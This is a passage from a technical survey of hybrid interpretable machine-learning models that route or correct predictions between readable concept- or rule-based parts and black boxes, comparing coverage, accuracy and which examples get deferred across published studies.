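Their experts are either linear formulas over the concepts or symbolic expressions. To get the symbolic ones, they train small neural networks as placeholders. A search program then looks for a short expression that reproduces each placeholder, using only operations the user allows, such as addition and multiplication. The form of the experts can matter more than their number. On pictures of a pendulum, five linear experts predicted its position with an average error of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for one symbolic expert. In one run, the search recovered the true formula, 8 sin θ + 10, almost exactly.

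The table gives the classification accuracy of one to five linear experts. The second column gives the accuracy of a single neural network that receives only the concepts.

| Images | One network on the concepts | 1 expert | 2 experts | 5 experts | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 85 concepts | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 74.5% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
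| Birds, 112 concepts | 70.4% | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Birds, shorter list | 56.1% | 54.6% | 68.4% | 69.1% | 81.3% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 81.8% | 81.5% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Adding the second expert produces nearly all of the gain, which is largest where the concept list is short. With nine animal concepts, even a flexible network gets only 74.5%, so it seems that predicting from the concepts alone can't do much better. Two linear formulas over the same concepts reach 97.3%, so the extra information must come through the selector.

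Choosing between two experts can add this much if many species come in pairs with the same nine answers. One expert can then name the first species of each pair, and the other expert can name the second. The concepts narrow the answer to two species, and the black box chooses between them. A reader who sees only the chosen formula would think the concepts alone had determined the species.

The formulas are also long. De Santis and colleagues measure size by counting every concept, number and operation. For 200 bird species and 112 concepts, the version with one linear expert has about 67,000 of these elements, and the version with five experts has about 89,000. A person can check the formula for one species but can hardly check the whole model.

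### The same photographs, routed and corrected

PCBM-h, the concept model with an opaque correction, has no gate. As Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe it, the score is a sum:

$$
\text{score}(x) = g(c) + r(x).
$$

Here *g* is an interpretable function of the concepts *c*, and *r* is a black box that takes the image.

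Suppose the readable score for "warbler" starts at −1 and rises by 1.5 for grey legs and by 1 for a solid belly. A total above zero means "warbler". In the routed version, the gate sends a photograph to the expert if the bird has both features and to the black box otherwise. The values below are invented.

| Photograph | Concepts present | Readable score | Routed label | Correction | Corrected score | Corrected label |
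|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | grey legs, solid belly | 1.5 | warbler (expert) | −0.5 | 1.0 | warbler |
| B | grey legs, solid belly | 1.5 | warbler (expert) | −2.0 | −0.5 | other |
| C | grey legs | 0.5 | warbler (black box) | +2.5 | 3.0 | warbler |

Routing gives a complete explanation for the labels of A and B but none for the label of C. Any photograph with the same concepts as A or B gets the same label, and the black box cannot change it.

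With correction, every photograph has a partial explanation. For A, the concepts contribute 1.5 towards "warbler" and the black box subtracts 0.5. For B, the concepts also contribute 1.5, but the label is "other", so the reader can see that the correction reversed the result but not why. If B is another species, the correction has fixed a mistake that the routed model makes, which is how this design gains accuracy.

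The correction changes a label only if it outweighs the readable score, so a designer could cap the correction to limit which labels it changes. With a cap of 1 in either direction, the concepts alone would determine every label whose readable score was above 1 or below −1. That includes the labels for A and B, so the correction could no longer fix B's label.

### How much of the output does the readable part explain?

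Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, use the same kind of sum for tables. They contrast it with earlier hybrids, which divide up the inputs, whereas theirs divides up the output. The prediction is

$$
f(x) = \sum_j \pi_j(x_j) + \kappa(x),
$$

where π<sub>*j*</sub> is the contribution of feature *j* alone and κ is a collection of boosted trees that captures how features interact. In their example, the model predicts an income of $150,000. A doctorate contributes $40,000, a computer science degree $80,000 and a job in California $20,000. The trees add the last $10,000, which has no breakdown.

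Wang and colleagues measure the readable share by taking the variation in the true values that the readable part explains alone and dividing it by the variation that the full model explains. On eight datasets, this share ranged from 20% for household energy use to 100% for ship engine data. The full model was usually about as accurate as boosted trees alone.

The share can be low even when a readable model would do almost as well as the full model. On crime data, the full model explained 92% of the variation and its readable part alone explained only 22%, a share of about 24%. A separate readable model of the same additive type explained 91%. The trees in the full model had learned patterns that a readable model could also capture. This can happen because trees can learn the effects of single features, and Wang and colleagues chose the penalties on the two parts for accuracy alone.

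They also asked 57 people, mostly students of technical subjects, to rate how easy several models were to understand. When the opaque part made up 10% of the prediction, the ratings were close to those for a linear model with seven features. The ratings fell when the opaque part made up 40%, and some participants called that model vague. The survey did not test whether people understood the predictions.

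### Counting the labels that depend on the opaque part

Debot and Marra propose a measure for individual labels, the sidechannel independence score. "Sidechannel" is their word for any opaque information that bypasses the concepts. They run the model twice, once normally and once with the opaque part fixed at a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The score is the share of inputs whose label stays the same:

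$$
\text{SIS} = P(\text{normal label} = \text{label with the opaque part fixed}).
$$

In the warbler example, the average correction is zero. Holding the correction at zero changes only B's label, so the score is two thirds. Photograph C counts as independent, although five sixths of its corrected score came from the black box. With 95% confidence, a score measured on 1,000 test inputs is within 4.3 percentage points of the true score.

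Debot and Marra tested five kinds of model on celebrity photographs and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add. One model, with a linear layer over concepts and opaque values, was similar to PCBM-h, which they did not test. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digits, where the concepts contain everything needed for the sum.

One reason is that the readable part may be too simple for the task. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this rule, so a linear model gets the answer from the opaque part, even though the concepts determine it. On the digit task, the accurate linear models depended entirely on the opaque part, and the others didn't depend on it but were very inaccurate.

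Much of the reliance is avoidable when the readable part is flexible enough. Debot and Marra added a training penalty for differences between the normal and fixed predictions. On the task of judging whether a celebrity is young, the penalty lowered the linear model's accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from opaque values to concepts such as grey hair.

Their definition also treats a selector as opaque, so it applies to the mixture of concept experts. With nine animal concepts, two experts labeled 97.3% of the photographs correctly, while a network limited to the concepts labeled 74.5% correctly. If the choice of expert no longer depended on the image, at least about 23% of the labels would have to change, so the score would be at most about 77%, even though every expert is a readable formula.

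A model can also rely on its opaque part for only certain classes. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives each class of clothing its own opaque value. This value varied a lot from picture to picture for shirts and T-shirts, which the concepts cannot tell apart, but hardly varied for some classes that the concepts identify fully, such as trousers. A user of such a model would know which labels to treat as unexplained.

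### Rules only where the black box is unsure

Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, reverse the usual order by keeping the black box's label when its confidence is above 0.6 and using rules otherwise. The FOLD-R++ algorithm learns these rules, which can have exceptions. One of the simplest rules predicts chronic kidney disease when a patient's serum creatinine is above 1.2.

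They combined the rules with four types of black box on five medical and biological datasets. Of the 20 combinations, six were significantly more accurate than the black box alone and two were significantly less accurate. The largest gains came with support vector machines, a type of classifier that did poorly on several of these datasets.

| Data | Support vector machine alone | Hybrid | Rules alone |
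|---|---|---|---|
| Protein location | 57.1% | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| Autism screening | 72.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Heart disease | 63.5% | 71.3% | 74.3% |
| Kidney disease | 91.4% | 93.1% | 62.0% |

In the first three rows, the rules alone do about as well as the hybrid or better, and they explain every case. Only the kidney data shows a clear benefit from combining two models.

Part of the gain may be unrelated to the rules. In one autism case, the support vector machine predicted "autistic" with a confidence of 0.01. The more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the predicted label contradicted the classifier's own probability estimate. Choosing the more likely class would have fixed such cases without rules.

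The hybrid records a rule-based explanation for every patient, but the rules determine the label only in uncertain cases. For one breast tumour, a neural network predicted "malignant" with almost full confidence while the rules indicated "benign". The hybrid kept the network's correct label but stored the rules' explanation for "benign". Wielinga and Heyninck do not report how many labels came from the rules. A more confident black box would leave fewer labels to the rules, so fewer of the recorded explanations would account for the decision.

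## How much of the data can be explained without losing accuracy?

On tabular data, short rule lists can often label more than two thirds of the examples while the hybrid stays within half a percentage point of the black box's accuracy. The share ranges from 12% to almost 100% across datasets, and it also depends on how detailed the rules may be and how large a loss in accuracy is treated as negligible. On bird photographs, a decision tree over concepts explained 57% of the labels, but the accuracy it preserved was that of a concept bottleneck model, which is usually less accurate than the black box.

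### Reading a coverage-accuracy curve

A coverage-accuracy curve shows the best accuracy of the whole hybrid at each level of coverage. At the left end the designer requires no coverage and may use any hybrid or the black box alone. At the right end the model has to explain every label. For a required coverage, the designer picks the most accurate hybrid that covers at least that share, so the curve never rises from left to right. The ten invented warbler photographs give a curve with three steps:

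| Required coverage | Best hybrid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| up to 40% | rule 1, then black box | 90% |
| above 40%, up to 70% | rules 1 and 2, then black box | 80% |
| above 70% | rules 1 and 2, then "other" | 70% |

The black box alone labels 80% correctly, so a designer who refuses to lose any accuracy can explain up to 70% of the labels. Schwartz and colleagues summarize a curve by its average height, which here is 0.4 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.3 × 70% = 81%. The average makes methods easy to compare, but it doesn't show where the curve drops.

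Published curves differ in ways that change the answer. Frost and colleagues plot only the rules' accuracy on the examples the rules cover. Such a curve starts high because the first rules have the lowest error rates, and it leaves out the black box's mistakes on the other examples. The accuracy loss that counts as acceptable also varies. Frost and colleagues accept up to half a point of extra validation error, while Heile and colleagues count anything within two points of the black box as close. Finally, picking the best hybrid at each coverage by its test accuracy makes the curve look slightly too good. The average score of Schwartz and colleagues has this bias. Ferry and colleagues avoid it by choosing hybrids on validation data and measuring them on separate test data.

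### Why might a middle level of coverage be best?

In the warbler example, the hybrid with 40% coverage beats the black box. Ferry and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this could happen more widely. In their analysis, each part of the hybrid learns only from the examples in its own region, and is more likely to overfit when it has fewer of them. Higher coverage leaves fewer examples for the black box and lower coverage leaves fewer for the simple model, so there is a "sweet spot" in between.

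The argument assumes that the designer knows the right region in advance, that some hybrid of the allowed kind makes no errors at all, and that training finds a hybrid that fits all *M* training examples. Let |*H*<sub>c</sub>| and |*H*<sub>s</sub>| be the numbers of possible black boxes and simple models, and *C* the coverage. The probability that the trained hybrid's true error exceeds ε is then at most

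$$
|H_c|\bigl((1-C)e^{-\varepsilon}+C\bigr)^M+|H_s|\bigl(Ce^{-\varepsilon}+1-C\bigr)^M+(1-|H_c|)\,C^M+(1-|H_s|)(1-C)^M .
$$

The first term comes from three steps:

1. A black box that errs on more than a share ε of the inputs outside the region labels *m* training examples from there without a mistake with probability at most *e*<sup>−ε*m*</sup>.
2. There are |*H*<sub>c</sub>| candidates, so the chance that any bad one passes is at most |*H*<sub>c</sub>|*e*<sup>−ε*m*</sup>.
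3. Each of the *M* examples falls outside the region with probability 1 − *C*, and averaging over the possible values of *m* gives the term.

The second term applies the same argument to the simple model. The last two account for the cases in which every example goes to one model and the other has no examples to learn from.

In the following example, the bound is lowest at an intermediate coverage. Ferry and colleagues use as simple models all decision trees with three levels of questions over 200 yes-or-no features, about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> trees. Suppose there are 10<sup>30</sup> times as many black boxes, 1,000 training examples and a tolerated error of 20%. At 10% coverage, the simple model gets about 100 examples and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. At 50% coverage, the black box gets about 500 examples, too few for so many candidates, so the bound again exceeds 1. At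 33% coverage, the bound falls to about 2 in 100 million. With 2,000 examples, the best coverage rises to about 41%. Ferry and colleagues, who average over all values of ε, also find that a more complex black box lowers the best coverage and more data raises it.

They warn that the bound is loose and that readers should take the exact values "with a grain of salt". The bound adds up the failure probabilities of all the candidates as if no two could fail together. It also assumes a perfect hybrid, which is far from true for noisy problems such as predicting reoffending, where the best models get about a third of the cases wrong. Most methods also train the black box on all the data, so raising coverage takes no examples away from it. The bound is a reason to try several levels of coverage, as Ferry and colleagues also recommend, but a designer can't use it to choose among them.

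### How far can a greedy rule list fall short of the best one?

Frost and colleagues prove a guarantee of a different kind, for the greedy search that keeps adding the rule with the lowest error rate. Suppose some list of *k* rules covers a share *c* of the training data and mislabels a share *b* of the examples it covers. For any 0 < α < β < 1, the search can return a list with

- at most *k*/α rules,
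- coverage of at least (1 − β)*c*, and
- mistakes on at most a share *b*/(β − α) of the covered examples.

With α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, the search finds a list that is at most four times as long as the best list, covers at least half as much and has at most four times the error rate. If the best list has five rules, 60% coverage and a 2% error rate, the search finds one with at most 20 rules, at least 30% coverage and an error rate of at most 8%.

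The proof compares the search with the best list at each step. Until the search reaches its target, at least a share β of the examples that the best list covers are still available. Some of the best list's rules may now cover too few of these to qualify, but together those rules cover at most a share α. The other rules cover at least β − α of the examples and make, at worst, all of the best list's mistakes. So at least one of them has an error rate of *b*/(β − α) or less, and the greedy search picks a rule at least as good.

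The rules can be harder to read under this guarantee, because each new rule may combine up to *k* of the original conditions. The designer must also know the length and coverage of the best list to choose the right settings. The theorem counts the rules' mistakes on covered examples but doesn't compare them with the black box's mistakes on the same examples. If the rules cover 30% of examples and err on 8% of those, while the black box would err on 2%, the hybrid's accuracy is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 percentage points lower than the black box's.

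All of this concerns the training data. Frost and colleagues add a bound for new data, but it requires many examples. If a list has five rules chosen from 300 candidates and covers at least half the data, the bound requires more than a million examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the list's coverage and error rate on new data are each within five points of their training values.

### How much could a smarter tree gain?

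A designer can grow an ordinary decision tree and then decide which leaves defer, or search for a tree that takes deferral into account from the start. Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit on what the second approach can gain. Let *R* be the error of the ordinary tree when it never defers, and *R*<sup>\*</sup> the lowest error that any allowed tree could reach without deferring. At every level of coverage, the converted tree's error exceeds that of the best possible hybrid by at most

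$$
R\,(1-2R^*)+\delta+u .
$$

Here δ is the loss from choosing the wrong leaves to defer, and *u* measures how unevenly the black box's mistakes are spread over the data. If both are zero and the ordinary tree is as good as any (*R* = *R*<sup>\*</sup>), the limit reaches its maximum of 12.5 percentage points at *R* = 1/4. For a tree with 5% error, the limit is 4.5 points.

To see why, let *z* be the black box's error rate plus the penalty for deferring one example, and suppose the black box has the same error rate everywhere. The converted tree's loss is *R* if it never defers and *z* if it always defers, so its lowest loss is at most the smaller of the two. The best hybrid can do better by deferring only in leaves where the labels are mixed. But the majority label in a leaf is wrong at most half the time, so deferring leaves at least 2*z* times the leaf's original loss. The best hybrid's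 loss is thus at least 2*zR*<sup>\*</sup> when *z* is below one half. The gap between these two bounds is greatest at *z* = *R*, where it equals *R* − 2*RR*<sup>\*</sup>. A convexity argument turns this limit on loss at each penalty into a limit on error at each coverage, for curves that join neighbouring hybrids with straight lines.

Two invented trees reach the limit exactly. Each misclassifies 25% of the data without deferral, and the black box makes no errors. In the first tree, every leaf's majority label is wrong for 25% of its examples. In the second, half the data is in leaves with no errors and the other half is in leaves with an even mix of labels. At 50% coverage, the first tree still misclassifies 12.5% of the data, while the second defers all the mixed leaves and makes no errors. An algorithm that scores trees only by their error without deferral would score the two equally.

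The bound is weaker when the black box's errors are unevenly spread. An example is Schwartz and colleagues' artificial dataset, on which the methods that use the black box while growing the tree beat simple conversion. One feature splits the examples into two halves. The black box is always right in one half and guesses in the other, so it errs on 25% of all examples. An even spread would put 12.5 points of that error in the bad half, but all 25 points are there. This excess of 12.5 points is added to the bound, which then allows a gap of up to 25 points and so rules out very little. But the excess can never be larger than the black box's total error rate, so the bound remains useful when the black box is very accurate.

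The theorem covers only two-class problems, and it limits the difference between trees, not how much accuracy a hybrid loses as coverage rises. Even a 12.5-point gap is large when hybrids and black boxes often differ by one or two points. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether smarter trees help in practice.

### Getting the coverage one asked for

To measure how accuracy changes with coverage, researchers need hybrids at many levels of coverage. The random searches used to train Hybrid Rule Set and Companion Rule List could not reliably produce them. When Ferry and colleagues trained Companion Rule List on census income data and required at least 25% coverage, half of the runs produced no hybrids with coverage between 25% and about 50%.

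Even when the search is stable, a given deferral penalty doesn't correspond to a fixed coverage. Heile and colleagues varied the penalties for their chains of trees on data about customers who cancel a service. The table gives averages over five splits.

| Deferral price | Coverage (high price per split) | Accuracy | Coverage (low price per split) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 95.7% |
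| 0.05 | 13% | 95.8% | 86% | 95.5% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 95.0% | 91% | 95.9% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 92.1% | 100% | 94.8% |

With a high penalty per split, doubling the deferral penalty from 0.05 to 0.1 raises coverage from 13% to 73%. A user who wanted 50% would have to find the right penalty by trial and error. Coverage also depends on how much complexity the designer tolerates. When the penalty per split is a tenth as large, the trees can use more splits, and the chain covers 91% of customers without losing accuracy.

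HybridCORELS avoids the problem because it enforces a hard minimum on coverage, whatever the penalty weights are. This minimum is guaranteed only on the training data, but coverage on new examples tends to be similar. In Heile and colleagues' experiments with a 25% cap on deferral, the average difference between training and test deferral was at most 1.5 percentage points on every dataset. Coverage is easier to estimate than accuracy because it doesn't depend on the labels.

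### What rule lists achieve

Frost and colleagues answer the question of this section most directly. On each of 13 datasets, they added as many rules as they could while keeping the hybrid's validation error within half a point of the black box's. Average coverage on the test data was 69% and the median was 80%, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average. Six of the datasets show how much the results vary:

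| Data | Black box | Hybrid | Coverage | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 82.1% | 81.9% | 12% | 1 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 100% | 100% | 27% | 1 |
| Diabetes | 75.9% | 75.6% | 63% | 4 |
| Census incomes | 84.0% | 83.5% | 90% | 21 |
| Spam | 95.6% | 94.4% | 91% | 20 |
| Reoffending | 66.8% | 66.6% | 99.9% | 15 |

Low coverage doesn't always mean the task is too complicated for a readable model. For the mushroom dataset, for example, the "black box" was itself a decision tree. The rules for that dataset could have only one condition each and had to cover at least a fifth of the examples, so there were few to choose from. The reoffending dataset, by contrast, hardly needs a fallback.

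Ferry and colleagues compared HybridCORELS with Hybrid Rule Set and Companion Rule List on three datasets, which covered 6,150 Florida defendants, 48,842 census income records and the employment status of 203,358 Texans. All three methods chose from the same candidate rules, and each had up to an hour per training run. HybridCORELS matched or beat the two older methods, except that its rules-first version did worse on the employment data when coverage was above 85%.

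On the income and employment data, HybridCORELS covered about 70% of people with no loss of accuracy with each of three black boxes. The methods differed little in accuracy. Among sample hybrids that covered 60% to 80% of the employment data, accuracy ranged from 72.8% (Hybrid Rule Set) to 74.0% (rules-first HybridCORELS).

On the defendants' records, the rules-first version was more accurate at medium coverage than the black box alone. With three rules covering 43% of defendants and a random forest handling the rest, its accuracy was 68.1%. Ferry and colleagues see this as the optimal intermediate coverage that their theory predicts. The result is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it, because the theory assumes a perfect hybrid and this one is wrong about almost a third of defendants. Ferry and colleagues leave for future work why the gain appeared mainly in the rules-first version.

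### Trees, lists and chains

In tests by Schwartz and colleagues on 15 real datasets, raising the required coverage from 25% to 75% lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 points, depending on the method. At a required coverage of 75%, the averages ranged from 83.0% to 84.1%, and exact search had the highest. Simple conversion nearly tied with the two methods that take deferral into account on these datasets.

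Some of this near-tie comes from the choice of datasets. On five of the 15, all the methods have identical scores. Two of these five, on software defects and thyroid disease, have so few positive cases that the trees score the same as always predicting the common class. The trees cover every example in these two datasets without losing accuracy, but they explain very little. The largest gaps, of up to about 11 points, occur on small datasets and favour different methods. For example, the sonar test set has only 63 recordings, so a single recording changes the score by 1.6 points. The average also leaves out three artificial logic puzzles on which exact search is known to have an advantage. On the hardest of them, exact search scored 72.5%, against 51.6% for one version of simple conversion.

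How researchers prepare the features can matter more than the choice of algorithm. To compare tree methods, Schwartz and colleagues reduced each numerical feature to whether its value was above or below the median. On the spam data, the converted tree scored 90.9% at 54% coverage and 83.0% at 80%, compared with 94.7% for the black box. In a separate experiment, they kept the numerical features and tuned the trees, and the average height of the accuracy-coverage curve rose from 87.5% to over 94%.

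That second experiment also compared trees with the decision lists of Frost and colleagues on 13 datasets. On the four largest, the two methods' average scores were within 0.4 points. The trees were slightly ahead overall, but only because of small datasets with noisy results. Frost and colleagues had found an advantage for lists when they compared one hybrid per method, but Schwartz and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared whole curves at equal coverage.

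Chains of small trees have produced some of the best results on tabular datasets where a single tree is clearly worse than a black box. Heile and colleagues allowed their chains to defer at most 25% of the test examples to XGBoost. The table shows the coverage that the chosen chains actually reached.

| Data | One tree, no deferral | Chain, then XGBoost | XGBoost alone | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
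| Bike rentals | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 85% |
| California house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 79% |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 81% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 80% |
| "Rl" (a benchmark task) | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% | 86% |

On the first three datasets, the chain recovers at least nine tenths of the accuracy that a single tree loses, and it defers about a fifth of examples or fewer. On "Rl" it recovers only about half. Two other datasets, on abalones and on doctor visits by older people, needed no deferral. Across all 25 datasets, sending about 40% of examples to XGBoost brought accuracy within two points of XGBoost's own.

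No competing hybrid managed this without deferring most of the data, but the comparison was not quite even. HybridCORELS had ten minutes per run, whereas Ferry and colleagues had allowed it an hour. Its published code also made the fallback XGBoost use the candidate rules instead of the original features, which may have made XGBoost less accurate.

### A tree that explains 57% of bird photographs

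Schwartz and colleagues also measured a curve for their tree over the CUB concepts, which applies up to eight tests before it predicts a species or defers. They used 4,794 photographs for training, 1,200 for validation and 5,794 for testing. One Inception v3 image network learned to predict the 112 concepts. A second, with 22.2 million parameters, learned to predict the species directly from the pixels and served as the black box.

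The tree used hard concepts, meaning each concept was either present or absent. Schwartz and colleagues converted the finished tree into a series of hybrids by varying the penalty for deferring to the black box.

The reference for accuracy was a soft concept bottleneck model, whose label predictor receives graded scores for the same 112 concepts. This predictor is a small neural network with 200 hidden units and about 60,000 parameters, so a person can read the concepts but can't follow how the network gets from them to a species. The hybrid matched the soft model's accuracy at 57% coverage, or about 3,300 of the test photographs.

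Two kingfishers show how the tree works. Both have a black bill and black upperparts, and neither has a black breast or an all-purpose bill shape, so they follow the same path through the first four questions. The fifth question is whether the back is grey. For the bird without a grey back, the tree goes on to correctly predict "green kingfisher". For the other, it goes through two more questions and then defers to the image network, which correctly predicts "belted kingfisher". A reader can follow both paths, but only the first explains the label.

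The 57% coverage is for a hybrid that only has to match the concept model's accuracy, not the image network's. The hybrid can therefore be less accurate than the image network, and all of that loss comes from the photographs the tree covers. In Koh and colleagues' original experiment, an ordinary image network was 2.4 points more accurate than the better of the two concept models. If the difference is the same here, the tree could be 2.4 / 0.57 = 4.2 points less accurate than the image network on the photographs it covers. A designer who wanted to match the image network's accuracy might have to accept lower coverage.

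The concepts are also predictions. If the concept network wrongly predicts a black bill, the tree follows the wrong branch. Schwartz and colleagues note that a path can misdescribe a bird even when it ends in the right species.

### Why 57% and 90% are not comparable

MoIE, the set of experts from "route, interpret, repeat", covered at least 90% of the photographs in the same collection. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so we can't conclude from them that MoIE explains more than the tree.

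| | Tree | MoIE |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 112, each present or absent | up to 108, with graded scores |
| Gate | the questions in the tree | a neural network for each expert |
| Interpretable part | one tree with at most eight questions per bird | six small neural networks |
| Black box | Inception v3 | ResNet-101 or a vision transformer |
| How researchers chose the coverage | equal accuracy to a soft concept bottleneck model | rounds continue until about 90% |
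| Explanation | the path that produces the label | a rule extracted after the prediction |

The choice of reference accuracy alone could reverse the ranking. With ResNet-101, MoIE and its residual network together scored 84% at 90% coverage, while the black box scored 88%. The concept models in that experiment scored at most 81%. Ghosh and colleagues could therefore have reported 90% coverage with no loss if they had required only the accuracy of a concept model, as Schwartz and colleagues did. Coverage might have been far lower if they had required the accuracy of the black box.

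The two percentages are also based on different definitions of "explained." Any two photographs that follow the same path through the tree get the same label. A rule extracted from MoIE names only a few concepts, but MoIE's gates use the graded scores of all the concepts, so another bird that fits the rule can go to a different expert or to the residual network and get a different label. Frost and colleagues point out that this can happen with any gate that works separately from the rules. Under the tree's stricter standard, some of MoIE's 90% would not count as explained. The tree would probably cover more than 57% if it could use graded scores or more than eight questions. A fair test would compare the two methods' accuracy at equal coverage, using the same concept scores and black box for both.

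## Which examples end up in the black box, and are they the hard ones?

The examples that reach the black box are usually harder than average, and the black box makes more mistakes on them than on the rest. Deferring them raises accuracy only if the readable model would have made even more mistakes. On noisy data the readable model may do just as well, and small chance differences in training can then determine who gets an explanation. Rule hybrids trained on court and census records have also explained far fewer decisions for some demographic groups than for others.

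### Three ways for an example to be hard

A bird photograph may be hard only for the readable model. If two species differ in a wing marking that isn't on the concept list, the rules can't distinguish them, while an image network can detect the marking. A photograph may also be hard for every available model, for instance because the bird is distant and blurred. Finally, the label may be unreliable. An annotator may have entered the wrong species, or, in a task such as predicting rearrest, two people with identical records may have different outcomes.

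Difficulty is a reason to defer to a black box only when an example is hard for the readable model but not for the black box. The leaf rule of Schwartz and colleagues makes this precise by comparing the majority label's error rate with the black box's error rate plus a penalty for deferring. The invented leaves below use a penalty of 0.05, or five percentage points of error.

| Photographs in the leaf | Error of the majority label | Error of the black box | Black box plus price | Result |
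|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear views | 2% | 1% | 6% | the tree labels them |
| Species that differ in an unlisted concept | 30% | 5% | 10% | the tree defers |
| Distant blurs | 40% | 38% | 43% | the tree labels them |
| Clear views with one label in five wrong | 20% | 20% | 25% | the tree labels them |

The tree keeps the blurred birds even though it gets 40% of them wrong, because the black box would do almost as badly and its predictions would come without an explanation. A classifier with a reject option incurs a fixed penalty for each input it rejects, so with a penalty of 0.15 it would reject the inputs in every leaf in the table except the first. That makes sense if a person can take a second look or a better photograph, but a second model with the same blurred picture adds little.

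Many hybrids never compare the two models on the same examples. The greedy decision list of Frost and colleagues picks rules by their own error rates, so the black box gets the examples that the rules label badly, whatever the reason. Heile and colleagues include a simple baseline with the same problem, a logistic regression that defers whenever its estimated probability is close to 0.5. An estimate near 0.5 can mean either that the model is too simple or that the outcome is nearly random.

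### Do the leftovers get harder with each round?

Ghosh and colleagues argue that "route, interpret, repeat" leaves harder images to the residual network in each round. Some of their plots show "proportional accuracy", a model's accuracy multiplied by its coverage. For the birds with the vision transformer, the first expert and the first residual network have a combined proportional accuracy of about 0.92, most of it from the residual network. By the last round, the experts contribute most of the total.

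This would happen even if all the photographs were equally hard. A residual network that is always 90% accurate contributes 0.72 when it labels 80% of the images and 0.09 when it labels 10%.

Ghosh and colleagues also plotted how often the residual network and the original black box correctly labelled the images left over after each round. The residual network's accuracy fell as the rounds went on, and they call the original black box's performance on the same images similarly "abysmal". Retraining the head therefore can't be the only reason for the low scores.

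The bird photographs left over by the ResNet-101 experts are a milder case. The original black box labelled 85.4% of them correctly, compared with 88% of all the photographs. If the leftovers are a tenth of the data, the black box must have labelled about 88.3% of the rest correctly. That difference of about three points is too small to make the leftovers a separate class of hard photographs.

The experts' training may also concentrate the black box's mistakes in the leftovers. Each expert learns mainly to imitate the black box, and its gate selects for images where the imitation succeeds. An odd mistake by the black box is hard to reproduce with a small network that has only the concept scores, so the gate is likely to pass that image on. The leftovers would then be hard for this particular black box, though not necessarily for another one. Scoring the same images with a separately trained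 network would test this.

Even that test would not show whether these images are a good choice to send to the black box. That would also require an interpretable model's accuracy on the same images and a measure of how often human annotators agree about them. Without these figures, a low score for the black box could equally be due to blurred photographs, wrong labels or a missing concept.

### The accuracy implied by the published scores

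The main results for "route, interpret, repeat" list the experts' accuracy, their coverage and the accuracy of the whole hybrid, but not the accuracy of the residual network on the images it labels. One can calculate it. Let *C* be the coverage, and let *a*<sub>E</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub> and *a*<sub>H</sub> be the accuracies of the experts, the residual network and the hybrid. Then

$$
a_H = C\,a_E + (1-C)\,a_R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_R = \frac{a_H - C\,a_E}{1-C}.
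$$

For the birds with ResNet-101, this gives (0.84 − 0.90 × 0.86) / 0.10 = 0.66. For the animals with the transformer, it gives (0.94 − 0.94 × 0.97) / 0.06 = 0.47.

Ghosh and colleagues do not report these figures, which are derived from their published numbers. The figures are sensitive to rounding because dividing by a small deferred share magnifies any error in those numbers. The last column below allows for an error of up to half a percentage point in each published number.

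| Images (original network) | Share deferred | Implied accuracy of the residual network | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (ResNet-101) | 10% | 66% | 55–76% |
| Birds (transformer) | 5% | 71% | 47–91% |
| Animals (ResNet-101) | 9% | 76% | 64–87% |
| Animals (transformer) | 6% | 47% | 25–66% |

In all four tests, even the top of the range is below the original black box's accuracy on the whole dataset. The ranges are too wide to rank the tests against each other.

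This calculation doesn't work for the medical tests because their scores are AUROCs. An AUROC is computed from pairs of images, including pairs in which an expert scored one image and the residual network scored the other, so it can't be split into separate averages for the experts and the residual network.

A low implied accuracy doesn't prove that the deferred images are hard. The original transformer must have labelled at least five-sixths of the deferred animal images correctly, so most of them were difficult only for the experts and the retrained head. The other three tests have no such lower limit, because the original black box made more mistakes in each than there were deferred images.

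### Deferred examples in tabular data

Heile and colleagues trained single decision trees that could defer to XGBoost, and recorded the test error separately for the examples the tree labelled and those it deferred. The last two columns give the error of each kind of model when it labels every example alone.

| Data | Error on examples the tree labels | Error on deferred examples | Tree alone | XGBoost alone |
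|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pol" (a benchmark task) | 0.07% | 6.6% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Phishing websites | 0.7% | 11.8% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| Bike rentals | 1.6% | 14.9% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Wine quality | 4.7% | 19.5% | 16.6% | 11.4% |
| Home-equity credit | 25.6% | 36.4% | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| Reoffending | 31.6% | 36.2% | 32.8% | 32.4% |

On the phishing data, the error on deferred examples is 17 times the error elsewhere. On "Pol", the ratio is above 90, but the tree's error there is so close to zero, and varies so much between data splits, that the exact ratio means little. On the reoffending data, the two error rates are nearly equal.

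A tree that keeps the easy examples and defers the hard ones would produce a high ratio even if every deferral were worthwhile. Comparing the tree and the black box on the same deferred examples would show whether deferral helps.

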